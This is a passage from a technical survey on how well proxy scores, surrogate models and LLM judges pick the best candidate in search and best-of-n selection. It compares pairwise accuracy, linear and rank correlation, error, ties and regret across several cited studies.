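| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

A proxy that orders two thirds of pairs correctly therefore achieves half the possible gain. Improvements in pairwise accuracy help most when accuracy is close to 50%. Raising it from 50% to 60% achieves 31% of the possible gain, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 5%.

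Converting pairwise accuracy to a correlation assumes that the pairs are drawn at random from the pool the search will use. Pairs with an obvious winner are easier to order, so a test made up of them gives a higher accuracy and an implied correlation that is too high.

### A better judge against more candidates

Lee and colleagues used both formulas to study AI agents that write machine learning programs. These agents normally run each program to see how well it performs, which can take hours. Some save time by asking a language model to predict which of two programs will do better. The researchers instead trained a model, ForeCritic, on the outcomes of 5,000 pairs of programs. They call this kind of model a World Reward Model.

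ForeCritic chose the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, and in 71.5% of the 501 pairs where it had seen neither program in training. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time on all or part of the same collection, and the best of them was DeepSeek-V3.2 at 61.5%.

In the joint normal case, accuracies of 79.4% and 61.5% correspond to correlations of 0.80 and 0.35. With eight candidates, the better judge gains 1.14 standard deviations over a random pick and the weaker one gains 0.50. The weaker judge would need 907 candidates to match the better judge's gain from eight, because e(n) would have to rise from 1.42 to 3.21.

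The figure of 907 is an illustration, not a forecast for real agents. Lee and colleagues note that real scores, unlike normal variables, have an upper limit, and that a judge that compares pairs may not produce a consistent overall ranking. Whether more candidates are worthwhile also depends on the cost of writing them. The collection also leaves out near-ties, so both judges would probably be less accurate on random pairs.

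ForeCritic was also tested inside three agents on ten tasks. In two of the agents, it replaced running the programs during the search. Their average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, and they finished 4.4 and 7.5 times faster. In the third agent, it replaced a language model judge, and the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. Another fast judge, with a pairwise accuracy of 56%, lowered the average score of all three agents. This fits the formula's emphasis on accuracy, but there was only one run per task.

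### Linear or rank correlation?

Linear and rank correlation are nearly equal when proxy scores and true values are jointly normal, but they can differ widely otherwise. Suppose five designs have true values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and three proxies score them as follows.

| Proxy | Scores, in order of true value | Linear correlation | Spearman | Kendall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: reverses the four ordinary designs | 4, 3, 2, 1, 20 | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
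| D: swaps the two worst | 2, 1, 3, 4, 20 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| E: swaps the two best | 1, 2, 3, 20, 4 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16 |

Proxy C has a high linear correlation because of one exceptional design. It ranks that design first, so its regret here is zero. In a pool of ordinary designs, however, it would rank the worst one first, a problem that shows up in the rank correlations.

Proxies D and E show the opposite failure. Each puts exactly one pair in the wrong order, so their rank correlations are identical, but D's mistake loses no true value while E's loses 16. Linear correlation distinguishes them because it gives more weight to large gaps in true value.

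An outlier can also make a useful proxy look poor. Suppose five designs have true values of 1 to 5 and the proxy scores them correctly, except that a software fault gives the middle one a score of −95. The linear correlation falls to 0.04, although the search still picks the best design. Spearman's coefficient is 0.7, because it uses only ranks and the fault can move the design no lower than last place.

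Curved relations lower the linear correlation too. If the scores for the same five designs are 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the order is perfect but the linear correlation is 0.76. Taking logarithms of the scores raises it to 1, so users can straighten a curve with an increasing transformation before calculating the linear correlation.

The choice between linear and rank correlation also depends on the units of the true objective. Linear correlation treats equal gaps in true value as equally important. Brogden considered this reasonable for counts, such as objects produced or errors made, but doubtful for ratings, where a step from 2 to 3 may not be worth the same as a step from 4 to 5. For money, time or yield, linear correlation usually better reflects the gain from the search. For ratings with uncertain spacing, rank correlation requires fewer assumptions. Both are easy to calculate,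 and a large difference between them is a reason to plot the data and look for an outlier or a curved relationship.

Pairwise accuracy has a further weakness when outcomes involve chance. Lee and colleagues give the example of one program that always scores 0.6 and another that scores 0.61 with 51% probability and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, so a judge trained to predict winners should prefer it, even though its average score is only 0.31.

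### Rank correlation in evolutionary search

The gain formula covers a single choice from a pool. An evolutionary search ranks a new batch of candidates at every step, so the proxy needs to keep the search moving in the right direction. Engineers often check this by estimating the proxy's Kendall coefficient. They keep the proxy while the estimate is above a threshold, and retrain or refine it when the estimate falls below.

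Akimoto (2022), in *Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function*, gave a theoretical justification for this practice. His analysis covers a family of methods that includes a version of CMA-ES. These methods give each candidate a weight that depends on its rank, and shift the sampling distribution towards those with larger weights. The goal is to minimise the true objective, and Akimoto measures progress by its average over the current distribution. In outline, the argument has three steps:

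1. Assume that a step using the true ranks would lower this average by at least a certain amount in expectation.
2. A surrogate gives some candidates the wrong weights. The root-mean-square error in the weights is at most L√((1 − τ)/2), where τ is Kendall's coefficient and L measures how steeply the weights change with rank. The fraction (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the wrong order.
3. This limits how far the surrogate's step can differ from the true one. If the limit is small enough compared with the progress in step 1, the surrogate's step also lowers the average in expectation, provided that the step size is small.

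For a general objective, the required τ may be as high as 1 (perfect agreement). Akimoto obtained a lower threshold for convex quadratic objectives, which are bowl-shaped, when candidates are drawn from a normal distribution and the weights never favour a worse rank. Many smooth functions have roughly this shape near a minimum, so the result is also relevant to the final stage of other searches.

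Even this threshold is very strict. It equals 1 − M²/(9L²), where M is another constant that depends on the weights and the batch size. M cannot exceed L/6, so the threshold is never below 1 − 1/324, or about 0.997. The surrogate can therefore misorder at most about one pair in 650. Akimoto suspects that a lower threshold would be enough. The theorem shows that a sufficiently high Kendall coefficient guarantees steady improvement on average under these conditions, but it is little help in choosing a practical threshold.

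The theorem's coefficient also covers every candidate the search might draw. Users can only estimate it by measuring the true values of some candidates, and the theorem does not show how many such measurements a surrogate saves overall.

Akimoto points out that using Kendall's coefficient to judge surrogates can mean rejecting one that would do no harm. Suppose a search gives equal weight to the best 3 of 10 candidates and ignores the rest, and a surrogate identifies the right three but reverses the order within both groups. Kendall's coefficient would be −0.07, yet the search would take the same step as with the true ranks. He therefore proposes measuring the linear correlation between the weights candidates receive under the surrogate and under the true objective. In this example, that correlation is 1. He proves similar guarantees for this measure but leaves testing it in practice to future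 work.

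## Does agreement in order predict search results better than small error does?

Algebra shows that a proxy with a small error can choose bad candidates and that one with a large error can choose good ones, but it doesn't show how often either happens. To find out, researchers can train many proxies for the same task, run the same search with each, and check whether small error or good ordering predicts the results better. In the few studies that do this, measures of order usually do, but their advantage over error is sometimes small, and the best predictors focus on the top of the ranking.

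### Designs better than any in the training data

Tan and colleagues made this comparison on five tasks from Design-Bench, a public benchmark. The goal in Ant and D'Kitty is to design the body of a simulated robot so that it crawls quickly. In Superconductor, the goal is to find a material that stays superconducting at a high temperature. In TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10, it is to find DNA sequences of 8 or 10 letters that bind strongly to a particular protein. The training data contain only the worst 40% to 60% of the known designs, so the search has to find designs better than any the surrogate was fitted to.

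The researchers compared plain regression with four published methods meant to make surrogates more reliable outside their training data. They trained surrogates with each of the five methods using eight random seeds, which gave 40 surrogates per task. They measured each surrogate's MSE on high-scoring designs left out of the training data, then ran gradient ascent on the surrogate and recorded the true score of the best design it produced. They ranked the surrogates by MSE and by this true score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

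A coefficient of 1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better designs. The coefficient was 0.23 on D'Kitty and −0.24 on TF-Bind-8, where surrogates with smaller errors had a weak tendency to produce worse designs.

Tan and colleagues then tried a measure of how well a surrogate identifies the best designs, which they call the area under the precision–coverage curve (AUPCC). For a set of N designs, the calculation has three steps:

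1. List the k designs with the highest true values and the k designs with the highest scores. Precision at k is the number of designs on both lists, divided by k.
2. Repeat this for every k from 1 to N, and plot precision against coverage, which is k/N.
3. Calculate the area under the curve:

AUPCC ≈ (1/N) Σ (precision at k + precision at k+1)/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

For a large set, a perfect order gives an AUPCC close to 1 and a random order gives about 0.5.

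Unlike the rank correlations, AUPCC gives more weight to mistakes near the top, because one wrong design on a list of 2 lowers precision more than one wrong design on a list of 100. In the earlier five-design example, proxy D (which swaps the two worst designs) and proxy E (which swaps the two best) have the same rank correlations, but D's AUPCC is 0.75 and E's is 0.70. With only five designs, a perfect order scores 0.80, so E's mistake lowers AUPCC twice as much as D's. Like the rank correlations, though, AUPCC doesn't measure how much true value a mistake loses.

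The table shows how well each measure predicted the final designs on all five tasks.

| Task | Spearman correlation of MSE rank with final result | Spearman correlation of AUPCC rank with final result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

AUPCC did better on every task, by 0.36 on average. (For D'Kitty, the paper's plot gives 0.64 for AUPCC, while its table gives 0.50.) But on three of the five tasks, AUPCC predicted little. With 40 independent surrogates, a coefficient between about −0.31 and 0.31 could easily arise by chance. These 40 come from only five methods, so they are less informative than 40 independent ones.

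Both measures can fail to predict an individual method's search results. On D'Kitty, the methods Tri-Mentoring and COMs had average MSEs of about 71,600 and 0.30 on the withheld designs. Their best designs still scored almost the same, at 0.947 and 0.949 on a normalised scale. A difference in the level or scale of the predictions could explain the gap in error. Tri-Mentoring and plain gradient ascent both had an AUPCC of 0.40, but the best design from plain gradient ascent scored only 0.853.

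If order matters more than error, training a surrogate to rank designs correctly should also improve search results. Tan and colleagues trained surrogates with losses that penalise wrong rankings instead of wrong values. Surrogates trained with two of these losses, ListNet and RankCosine, had the best average places among 22 methods, although their errors on the withheld designs were among the largest of the seven methods compared on error.

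The choice of loss explains only part of this success. In the same training setup, ordinary MSE came third among ten losses. On Ant, it reached 0.933, close to ListNet's 0.949 and far above the 0.273 of plain gradient ascent. Changing only the loss in plain gradient ascent, from MSE to ListNet, raised the score just to 0.280, so most of the improvement on Ant must come from other parts of the setup. The same change in nine existing methods on all five tasks lowered the score in only 2 of 45 cases, but most gains were below 5%.

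### Proxies tested against complete tables of true values

A theorem by Ma and Zhao shows how much order a search needs. A proxy's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if, and only if, the proxy never ranks a candidate above one that is better by more than ε. Leaving ties aside, the proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the chosen candidate is worse than the best one by more than ε. The proxy must have ranked it above the best one, which the condition rules out.
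2. Suppose the proxy does misorder such a pair. Then those two candidates form a pool in which its choice falls short by more than ε.

The condition is strict because it covers every pool, including pools of two. A proxy that misorders some pairs may still do well on the pools that a real search encounters. Ma and Zhao therefore also compared metrics experimentally, on three tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate:

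- 1,152 combinations of settings for a gradient-boosting model, which predicts a medical outcome from many small decision trees;
- the 576 combinations of settings for a breast-cancer classifier that they used to study overestimation;
- 15,625 small neural networks from NAS-Bench-201, a public table of image classifiers and their accuracy after training.

They trained 432 proxies, using six types of model and several training set sizes. Half learned from a random sample of candidates, and the other half only from candidates below the median. They then measured each proxy's regret when it chose from random pools of 100 candidates, and compared how well three metrics tracked that regret.

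The first metric was R-squared, which ranks proxies within a single task in the same order as MSE because the spread of the true values is the same for every proxy. The second was how often a proxy misorders random pairs whose true values differ by more than a set tolerance. The third was a selection-based statistic, the rate at which a fresh random candidate beats the proxy's choice from a pool by more than that tolerance. The table shows the strength of each metric's Spearman correlation with regret.

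| Task and training sample | R-squared | Misordered pairs | Selection-based statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, random | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gradient boosting, below median | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Breast-cancer classifier, random | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Breast-cancer classifier, below median | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Neural networks, random | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Neural networks, below median | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

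Misordered pairs tracked regret better than R-squared in all six rows, but usually not by much. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row except the one for neural networks with a random training sample, where the interval is 0.65 to 0.84 for misordered pairs and 0.13 to 0.59 for R-squared.

The selection-based statistic did best in every case. Part of its advantage comes from simulating the same kind of choice that determines regret. Ma and Zhao acknowledge this and point out that their main figures rely on far more true evaluations than a user would normally run. With a more realistic 120 rounds of testing, the correlations fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, still higher than those for R-squared in every row.

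These results suggest that the proxy's ordering of the whole pool predicted search outcomes somewhat better than its error did, and that its behaviour at the point of selection predicted them much better.

### Searches that keep measuring true values

Many searches measure some true values as they go, which limits the damage a poor proxy can do. Habtemariam and Lee (2026) studied such a search in *Machine Learning-Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*. An agent-based model simulates many interacting individuals, such as traders or firms, and calibrating it means finding parameter values that make the simulation match observed data. Each simulation is slow and partly random.

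In each round, the search proposes 50 sets of parameters and a surrogate ranks them. The simulator runs only the top 25, and the surrogate retrains on the results. Over 50 rounds, this takes 1,275 simulator runs instead of 2,500. One version of the search uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far. This version uses the surrogate's scores only to pick the top half, so a wrong order within either half doesn't affect the search.

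The study tested five types of surrogate on two economic models. The best configurations with a surrogate recovered the true parameters with 20.0% and 63.8% less error than the best without one, and took 32.1% and 61.1% less time. The time savings are weak evidence of the surrogates' quality, because even a random ranking would halve the number of simulations in later rounds. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because they compare the best of 40 configurations with a surrogate against the best of 8 without, so the larger group had more chances of a lucky result. On average, no surrogate improved accuracy significantly, and the two simplest made it significantly worse in one of the settings. The study shows that a search can rely on a coarse ranking and lose little accuracy on average, but it did not directly test which metric best predicts success.

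Software configuration offers a more direct test, in which measures of order predict search results no better than measures of error do. A database or compiler may have dozens of settings that affect its speed, and measuring a single combination can take hours. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its average percentage error or by μRD, the average difference between a configuration's predicted and true ranks.

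Chen, Liang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy*, summarise their group's earlier finding that "accuracy can lie". The most and least accurate surrogates gave the best and worst tuning results in at most 20% of cases when the search updated the surrogate with each new measurement, and in at most 45% when it trained the surrogate once and then relied on it. These results suggest that any average over all configurations can be a poor guide. They are not simply evidence for choosing rank measures over error measures, because μRD is a measure of order.

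A proxy that orders candidates more accurately can still give a worse search result. This is partly because many searches move from one configuration to a similar one instead of comparing all the candidates at once, so they can get stuck. Suppose four configurations in a row have true values of 1, 3, 2 and 5, and a search starts at the first and moves to a neighbour only if it scores higher. With a perfect proxy, the search stops at the second configuration, for a regret of 2. A proxy that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 puts the middle pair in the wrong order, but leads the search to the best configuration.

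Chen and colleagues describe a similar case with real software, the machine learning library XGBoost. A decision tree matched the pattern of true performance much more closely than a Gaussian process did. But searches that used the Gaussian process found better configurations, because its predictions were smoother and its best region was in about the right place.

Based on this idea, they propose the rule that one surrogate is more useful than another if it better preserves the overall difficulty of the search problem and creates fewer or milder local traps. They tested the rule on 18 software systems, 10 types of surrogate and 16 search methods, and it identified the more useful surrogate in 78% of cases. Features of this kind correlated positively with the usual accuracy measures in fewer than 30% of cases, so they provide largely different information. However, smoothness helps only in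 searches that can get stuck, not in those that score every candidate and keep the best one.

### When a biased estimate gives a better ranking

Online companies test product changes by showing them to a random group of customers. The outcome they care about most, such as a customer's total spending over several years, may take too long to measure, so they judge the changes by a faster metric. To choose that metric, they rank the available ones by how closely their measured effects in past experiments followed the effects on the long-term outcome. Here, the metrics are the candidates and the estimated agreement is the score.

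This estimate is biased because both effects are measured on the same customers. If one group happens to contain keener shoppers, its early clicks and later spending both look better, which changes the apparent agreement between the two effects. Statisticians have developed corrections that remove this shared error, but *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) found that they can make the ranking worse.

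In a numerical example from the paper, metric A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the long-term outcome, and metric B has 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, giving 2.0 and 1.2. Removing that error exactly would restore the true values but shrink the gap between the metrics from 0.8 to 0.2. The random error from the limited number of experiments would stay the same, so it would be more likely to reverse the order. The corrected estimates would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably as before.

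Provenzano found the same pattern in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate metrics. Metrics with more shared error tended to have better true agreement with the long-term outcome (Spearman correlation 0.65). In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected estimates ordered 82% of pairs correctly. Two methods that removed all the shared error ordered only 73% and 64% correctly, even though they were given its exact size. A milder correction, which adjusted for noise in the candidate metric but kept the shared error, did best at 85%.

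The bias helps only when it favours the better candidates. When the simulation had no shared error, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, lower than that of all but one of the corrections. Corrections can also become worthwhile with more experiments.

Provenzano then used the methods to choose metrics for decisions in other real experiments. Methods that kept the shared error led to the best decisions, and the two most aggressive corrections led to the worst. The overall pattern closely matched the simulations, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant, and all the data came from one archive.

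Bias matters much more when a company needs to know the size of an effect. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) compared seven ways to estimate an effect before most of the final outcomes are available. One of them, the surrogate index, predicts each customer's final outcome from early signals such as website visits. It is very precise when the early signals capture the whole effect. In data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the signals did not capture the whole effect, and the estimate was biased by 24.9%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time.

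Such a bias might not alter the decisions of a company that launches every change with a positive effect, but it might matter to one that weighs the effect against the cost of the change. When there are enough early outcomes from a random sample of customers, Chen recommends using them to correct the predictions, with the surrogate index as a secondary check.

### When error and order agree

Error and order often give the same verdict. Suppose each proxy's score is the true value plus independent random noise, and the proxies differ only in the amount of noise. If the true values have a standard deviation of σ and the noise has a standard deviation of s, then

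MSE = s² and r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Reducing noise always lowers the error and raises the correlation. With σ = 10, reducing s from 10 to 5 lowers the MSE from 100 to 25 and raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89. If proxies differ only in noise, a user could choose between them with either metric. If the largest error is small enough, the proxy must pick the best candidate, as explained earlier.

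This may be why R-squared worked fairly well on Ma and Zhao's two tasks with only a few settings to choose, where its correlation with regret was 0.59 to 0.80. On Matbench Discovery, too, the crystal models with smaller errors usually produced fewer false positives. But Ma and Zhao warn that you can't tell from R-squared alone whether it is reliable on a new task.

The studies suggest several conditions under which error and order are likely to disagree:

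- **The candidates are combinations of separate parts.** R-squared did worst on the neural networks, and MSE did worst on the two DNA tasks, where smaller errors went with worse designs. In the neural network task, one likely reason is that average error largely reflects how well a proxy predicts the many poor networks. The average accuracy is about 69%, some 20 percentage points below the best.
- **The proxies have different levels or scales.** This is common when users compare different training methods, as the very large errors of Tri-Mentoring suggest. Rescaling the scores on a sample with known true values would make the errors more comparable.
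- **The measurements contain extreme errors.** In an example by Tan and colleagues, the true values follow the curve x², but one of four measurements is −12 instead of 4. The straight line with the smallest MSE slopes down, which reverses the true order, while a line trained with RankCosine slopes up. They chose the example to favour the ranking loss. In a larger simulation, both lines sloped up when 10% of the measurements were liable to large errors, but only the RankCosine line did at 20% or more.

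When Ma and Zhao trained proxies only on poor candidates, the correlation between R-squared and regret changed by no more than 0.05 on any task, even though this training forces the proxy to extrapolate. The correlation between misordered pairs and regret fell more on two of the three tasks, including a drop from 0.77 to 0.56 on the neural networks. A proxy's average ordering can therefore also become a weaker guide when the search has to go beyond the training data.

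The choice of metric matters least when many candidates are almost as good as the best one. In the breast-cancer task, about 25% of the combinations were within the tolerance of the best one, compared with 2.5% of the neural networks. Most proxies then have low regret, and the differences between them are hard to predict with any metric.

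## How can a highly correlated proxy still pick badly from a fixed pool?

The theorem by Ma and Zhao in the previous section shows that ranking one candidate above a clearly better one is enough to make a proxy choose badly from some pool. But one such reversal barely changes a correlation, because correlation averages over the whole sample. A proxy can therefore have a high correlation and still make the few ranking mistakes that lead to a bad pick.

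### One swap at the top

Ye and Zhang show how far apart correlation and regret can be. Their proof is for a loss. For a true objective to be maximised, it runs as follows:

1. Take N candidates with different true values, where the best is worth M more than the second best.
2. Let the proxy give every candidate its exact true value, except that it swaps the scores of the best two. The search picks the second-best candidate, so the regret is M.
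3. Two candidates have each moved by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/(N(N² − 1)).
4. One pair out of N(N − 1)/2 is in the wrong order, so Kendall's coefficient is 1 − 4/(N(N − 1)).

For 100 candidates, Spearman's coefficient is 0.99999 and Kendall's is 0.9996. Neither formula includes M, so the regret can be arbitrarily large without changing either coefficient.

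Linear correlation does depend on M, but it can also stay high when the regret is large. The swap leaves the mean and spread of the scores unchanged, so the linear correlation is 1 − M²/(Nσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the true values. With 100 candidates and a regret of one standard deviation, the correlation is still 0.99. If the scores and true values were jointly normal, a proxy with that correlation would have an average regret of only 0.025 standard deviations.

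A reversal can also involve two kinds of candidate that are both rare. Suppose 1% of candidates are excellent, and another 1% are duds that the proxy scores above everything else. The remaining 98% are worth barely more than the duds, and the proxy correctly ranks them below the excellent ones. The proxy's only serious mistake is ranking duds above excellent candidates, and only one random pair in 5,000 contains one of each. But a random pool of 100 has a 40% chance of containing at least one of each, and the search then picks a dud over an excellent candidate.

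This example follows a construction by Ma and Zhao. They prove that the chance of a serious mistake in a pool of N candidates is at most N(N − 1)/2 times the share of random pairs with a serious reversal. For a pool of 100, the multiplier is 4,950, so even a tiny share of such pairs can matter.

### Correlation shrinks among the top candidates

A proxy usually separates good candidates from poor ones more easily than it separates good candidates from each other. Its correlation is therefore lower among the leaders than over the whole pool, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. In the joint normal case, the size of the effect follows in four steps:

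1. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from their means. The true value is then y = rz + √(1 − r²)u, where z is the score and u is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Keep only the tenth of candidates with the highest scores, which means those with z above 1.28. Their average score is 1.755, and the variance of their scores is v = 1 + 1.282 × 1.755 − 1.755², or 0.169, compared with 1 in the whole pool.
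3. The noise keeps its full spread, because it is independent of the score. The variance of the true values in this group is therefore r²v + 1 − r², and their covariance with the scores is rv.
4. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation within the group:

r(top) = r√v / √(r²v + 1 − r²)

For r = 0.80, this is 0.329/0.684, or 0.48. The table gives the results for other correlations and cutoffs.

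| Whole pool | Top half by score | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The gain formula uses the correlation over the whole pool, so it already accounts for the proxy's difficulty in separating the top candidates. The mistake is to measure the correlation on a wide range of candidates and then use the proxy on a narrow one. For example, a chemist might test a proxy on molecules of every quality, then apply it to a set from which an earlier screen has removed the poor ones. If that screen kept only the tenth with the highest true values, the correlation would again fall from 0.80 to 0.48, because the joint normal distribution is symmetric in scores and true values.

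Real proxies do not always become less accurate near the top of their ranking. Ye and Zhang studied OSSCAR, a method for removing parts of a neural network, on a small language model. Its proxy was more accurate near the selected designs than over a broad sample in 68 of 75 comparisons. But this did not lead to demonstrably better choices. Of 25 independent tests of a selected design against a fixed alternative, 24 were inconclusive and one favoured the alternative.

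### Prompt difficulty can hide the ordering of answers

Researchers who test a reward model or a language model judge often collect answers to many prompts and calculate one correlation over all the answers. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt have two answers each, and two judges score all four answers.

| Prompt | True values | Judge F | Judge G |
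|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 9 | 9, 8 | 1, 2 |
| Hard | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 8, 9 |

Over all four answers, judge F's scores have a linear correlation of 0.95 with true quality, and judge G's have a correlation of −0.95. Yet F picks the worse answer to both prompts and G picks the better answer to both. The correlations mostly reflect that F scores answers to the easy prompt higher and G scores them lower, which doesn't affect the choice between answers to the same prompt. Reward models can resemble G, since the level of their scores can vary between prompts.

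This effect helps explain why the language model judge in Landesberg's study achieved only 21% of the possible gain despite an overall correlation of 0.47. The study covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference values were quality scores between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset, and they only approximate true quality.

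Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and reference values to isolate the ordering of answers, and the correlation fell to only 0.27. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and achieved an estimated 18.9% to 23.3% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval).

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference values. With these shares, the overall correlation is a weighted sum:

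r(overall) = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r(between prompts) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r(within prompts)

The weights are about 0.77 and 0.22, so the ordering of answers to the same prompt contributes only 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. If everything else stayed the same, a judge with no ability to order those answers would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

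This judge achieves 21% of the possible gain. The gain formula predicts 27% from the within-prompt correlation and 47% from the overall correlation. Landesberg attributes the gap between 21% and 27% to tied scores, unusual tails in the distributions, and noise that varies with quality.

The same pattern appeared with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
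|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was within 6 percentage points of the share of the gain, while the overall correlation exceeded that share by 11 to 23 points.

The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation should be smaller when prompts differ less from each other. Landesberg found this on 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, where only 30% of the variation in correctness was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30. The judge achieved 30% of the possible gain.

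The most worrying result comes from a test that resembles ordinary best-of-n. GPT-4.1-mini judged four responses from a single model to each prompt, and the stronger GPT-5.2 supplied the reference values. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference values, but its choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The test had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure is very uncertain.

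The choice of responses affects the correlation too. The Chatbot Arena data also included one deliberately poor response per prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Adding it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, because it widened the range of quality, the reverse of range restriction. The higher figures are accurate for a pool that contains such a response, since avoiding it is a real gain, but they are a poor guide to how well GPT-5 chooses between four competent answers.

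Rescaling the scores can improve the overall correlation without improving the choices. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve from each of the five judges' scores to the reference values. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain fell by only 0.3 percentage points, because an increasing curve cannot reverse the order of two answers.

### Coarse scores cause ties

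If a proxy gives several candidates the same top score, the search has to pick among them at random. In an example by Landesberg, four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same score. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average, so the expected regret is 0.16.

A proxy can have a high correlation with true value even if it gives many candidates the same score. Suppose ten candidates are worth 1 to 10, and a proxy gives the best five a score of 2 and the other five a score of 1. Its linear correlation is 0.87, and it correctly orders every pair that it does not tie. But the search can only pick at random from the top five, so on average it achieves 56% of the possible gain over picking at random from all ten. Accuracy on untied pairs is especially misleading because it excludes the ties that cause this loss.

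As the judge in Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. It tied 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference values tied only 16.1%. On pairs that neither tied, the judge agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting the judge's ties as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%. At least two responses shared the top score for 99% of 500 sampled prompts.

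The main problem is probably that the judge's scores bunched together on each prompt, rather than that too few scores were available. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that continuous scores achieved 57.6% of the possible gain, 20 levels achieved 54.9% and 5 levels achieved 40.8%. Using 20 levels therefore reduced the gain by less than 3 percentage points, although Landesberg describes that scale as a meaningful bottleneck. If scores were independent and evenly spread over 20 levels, only 5% of pairs would tie, far fewer than tied under the judge's bunched scores.

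A tie may mean that the judge cannot tell two responses apart, or only that its scores are too coarse to show the difference. To test this, Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs tied by the scores but not by the reference, the direct comparisons that named a winner were right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. The improvement is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included one of the deliberately poor responses.

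However, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores in a test with four responses per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. The samples are small, but they show that fewer ties do not guarantee better choices.

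Averaging repeated scores can also break ties. With five scores per response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The judge apparently could not reliably separate many of the tied responses.

### Right-or-wrong answers

If the true objective only marks answers right or wrong, researchers often measure a proxy by the area under its ROC curve. The curve plots T, the share of right answers that score at or above a threshold, against F, the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve, A, is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the pairwise accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

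Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show how this area relates to best-of-n on a single prompt. Let π be the share of the language model's answers that are right. With two answers, there are two ways to end up with a right one:

1. Both answers are right, with probability π².
2. One is right and the other wrong, with probability 2π(1 − π), and the proxy scores the right one higher, with probability A.

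The accuracy of best-of-2 is therefore π² + 2π(1 − π)A. Two proxies with the same area must have the same accuracy for n = 2, but for larger n the shape of the curve matters as well:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) n ∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))

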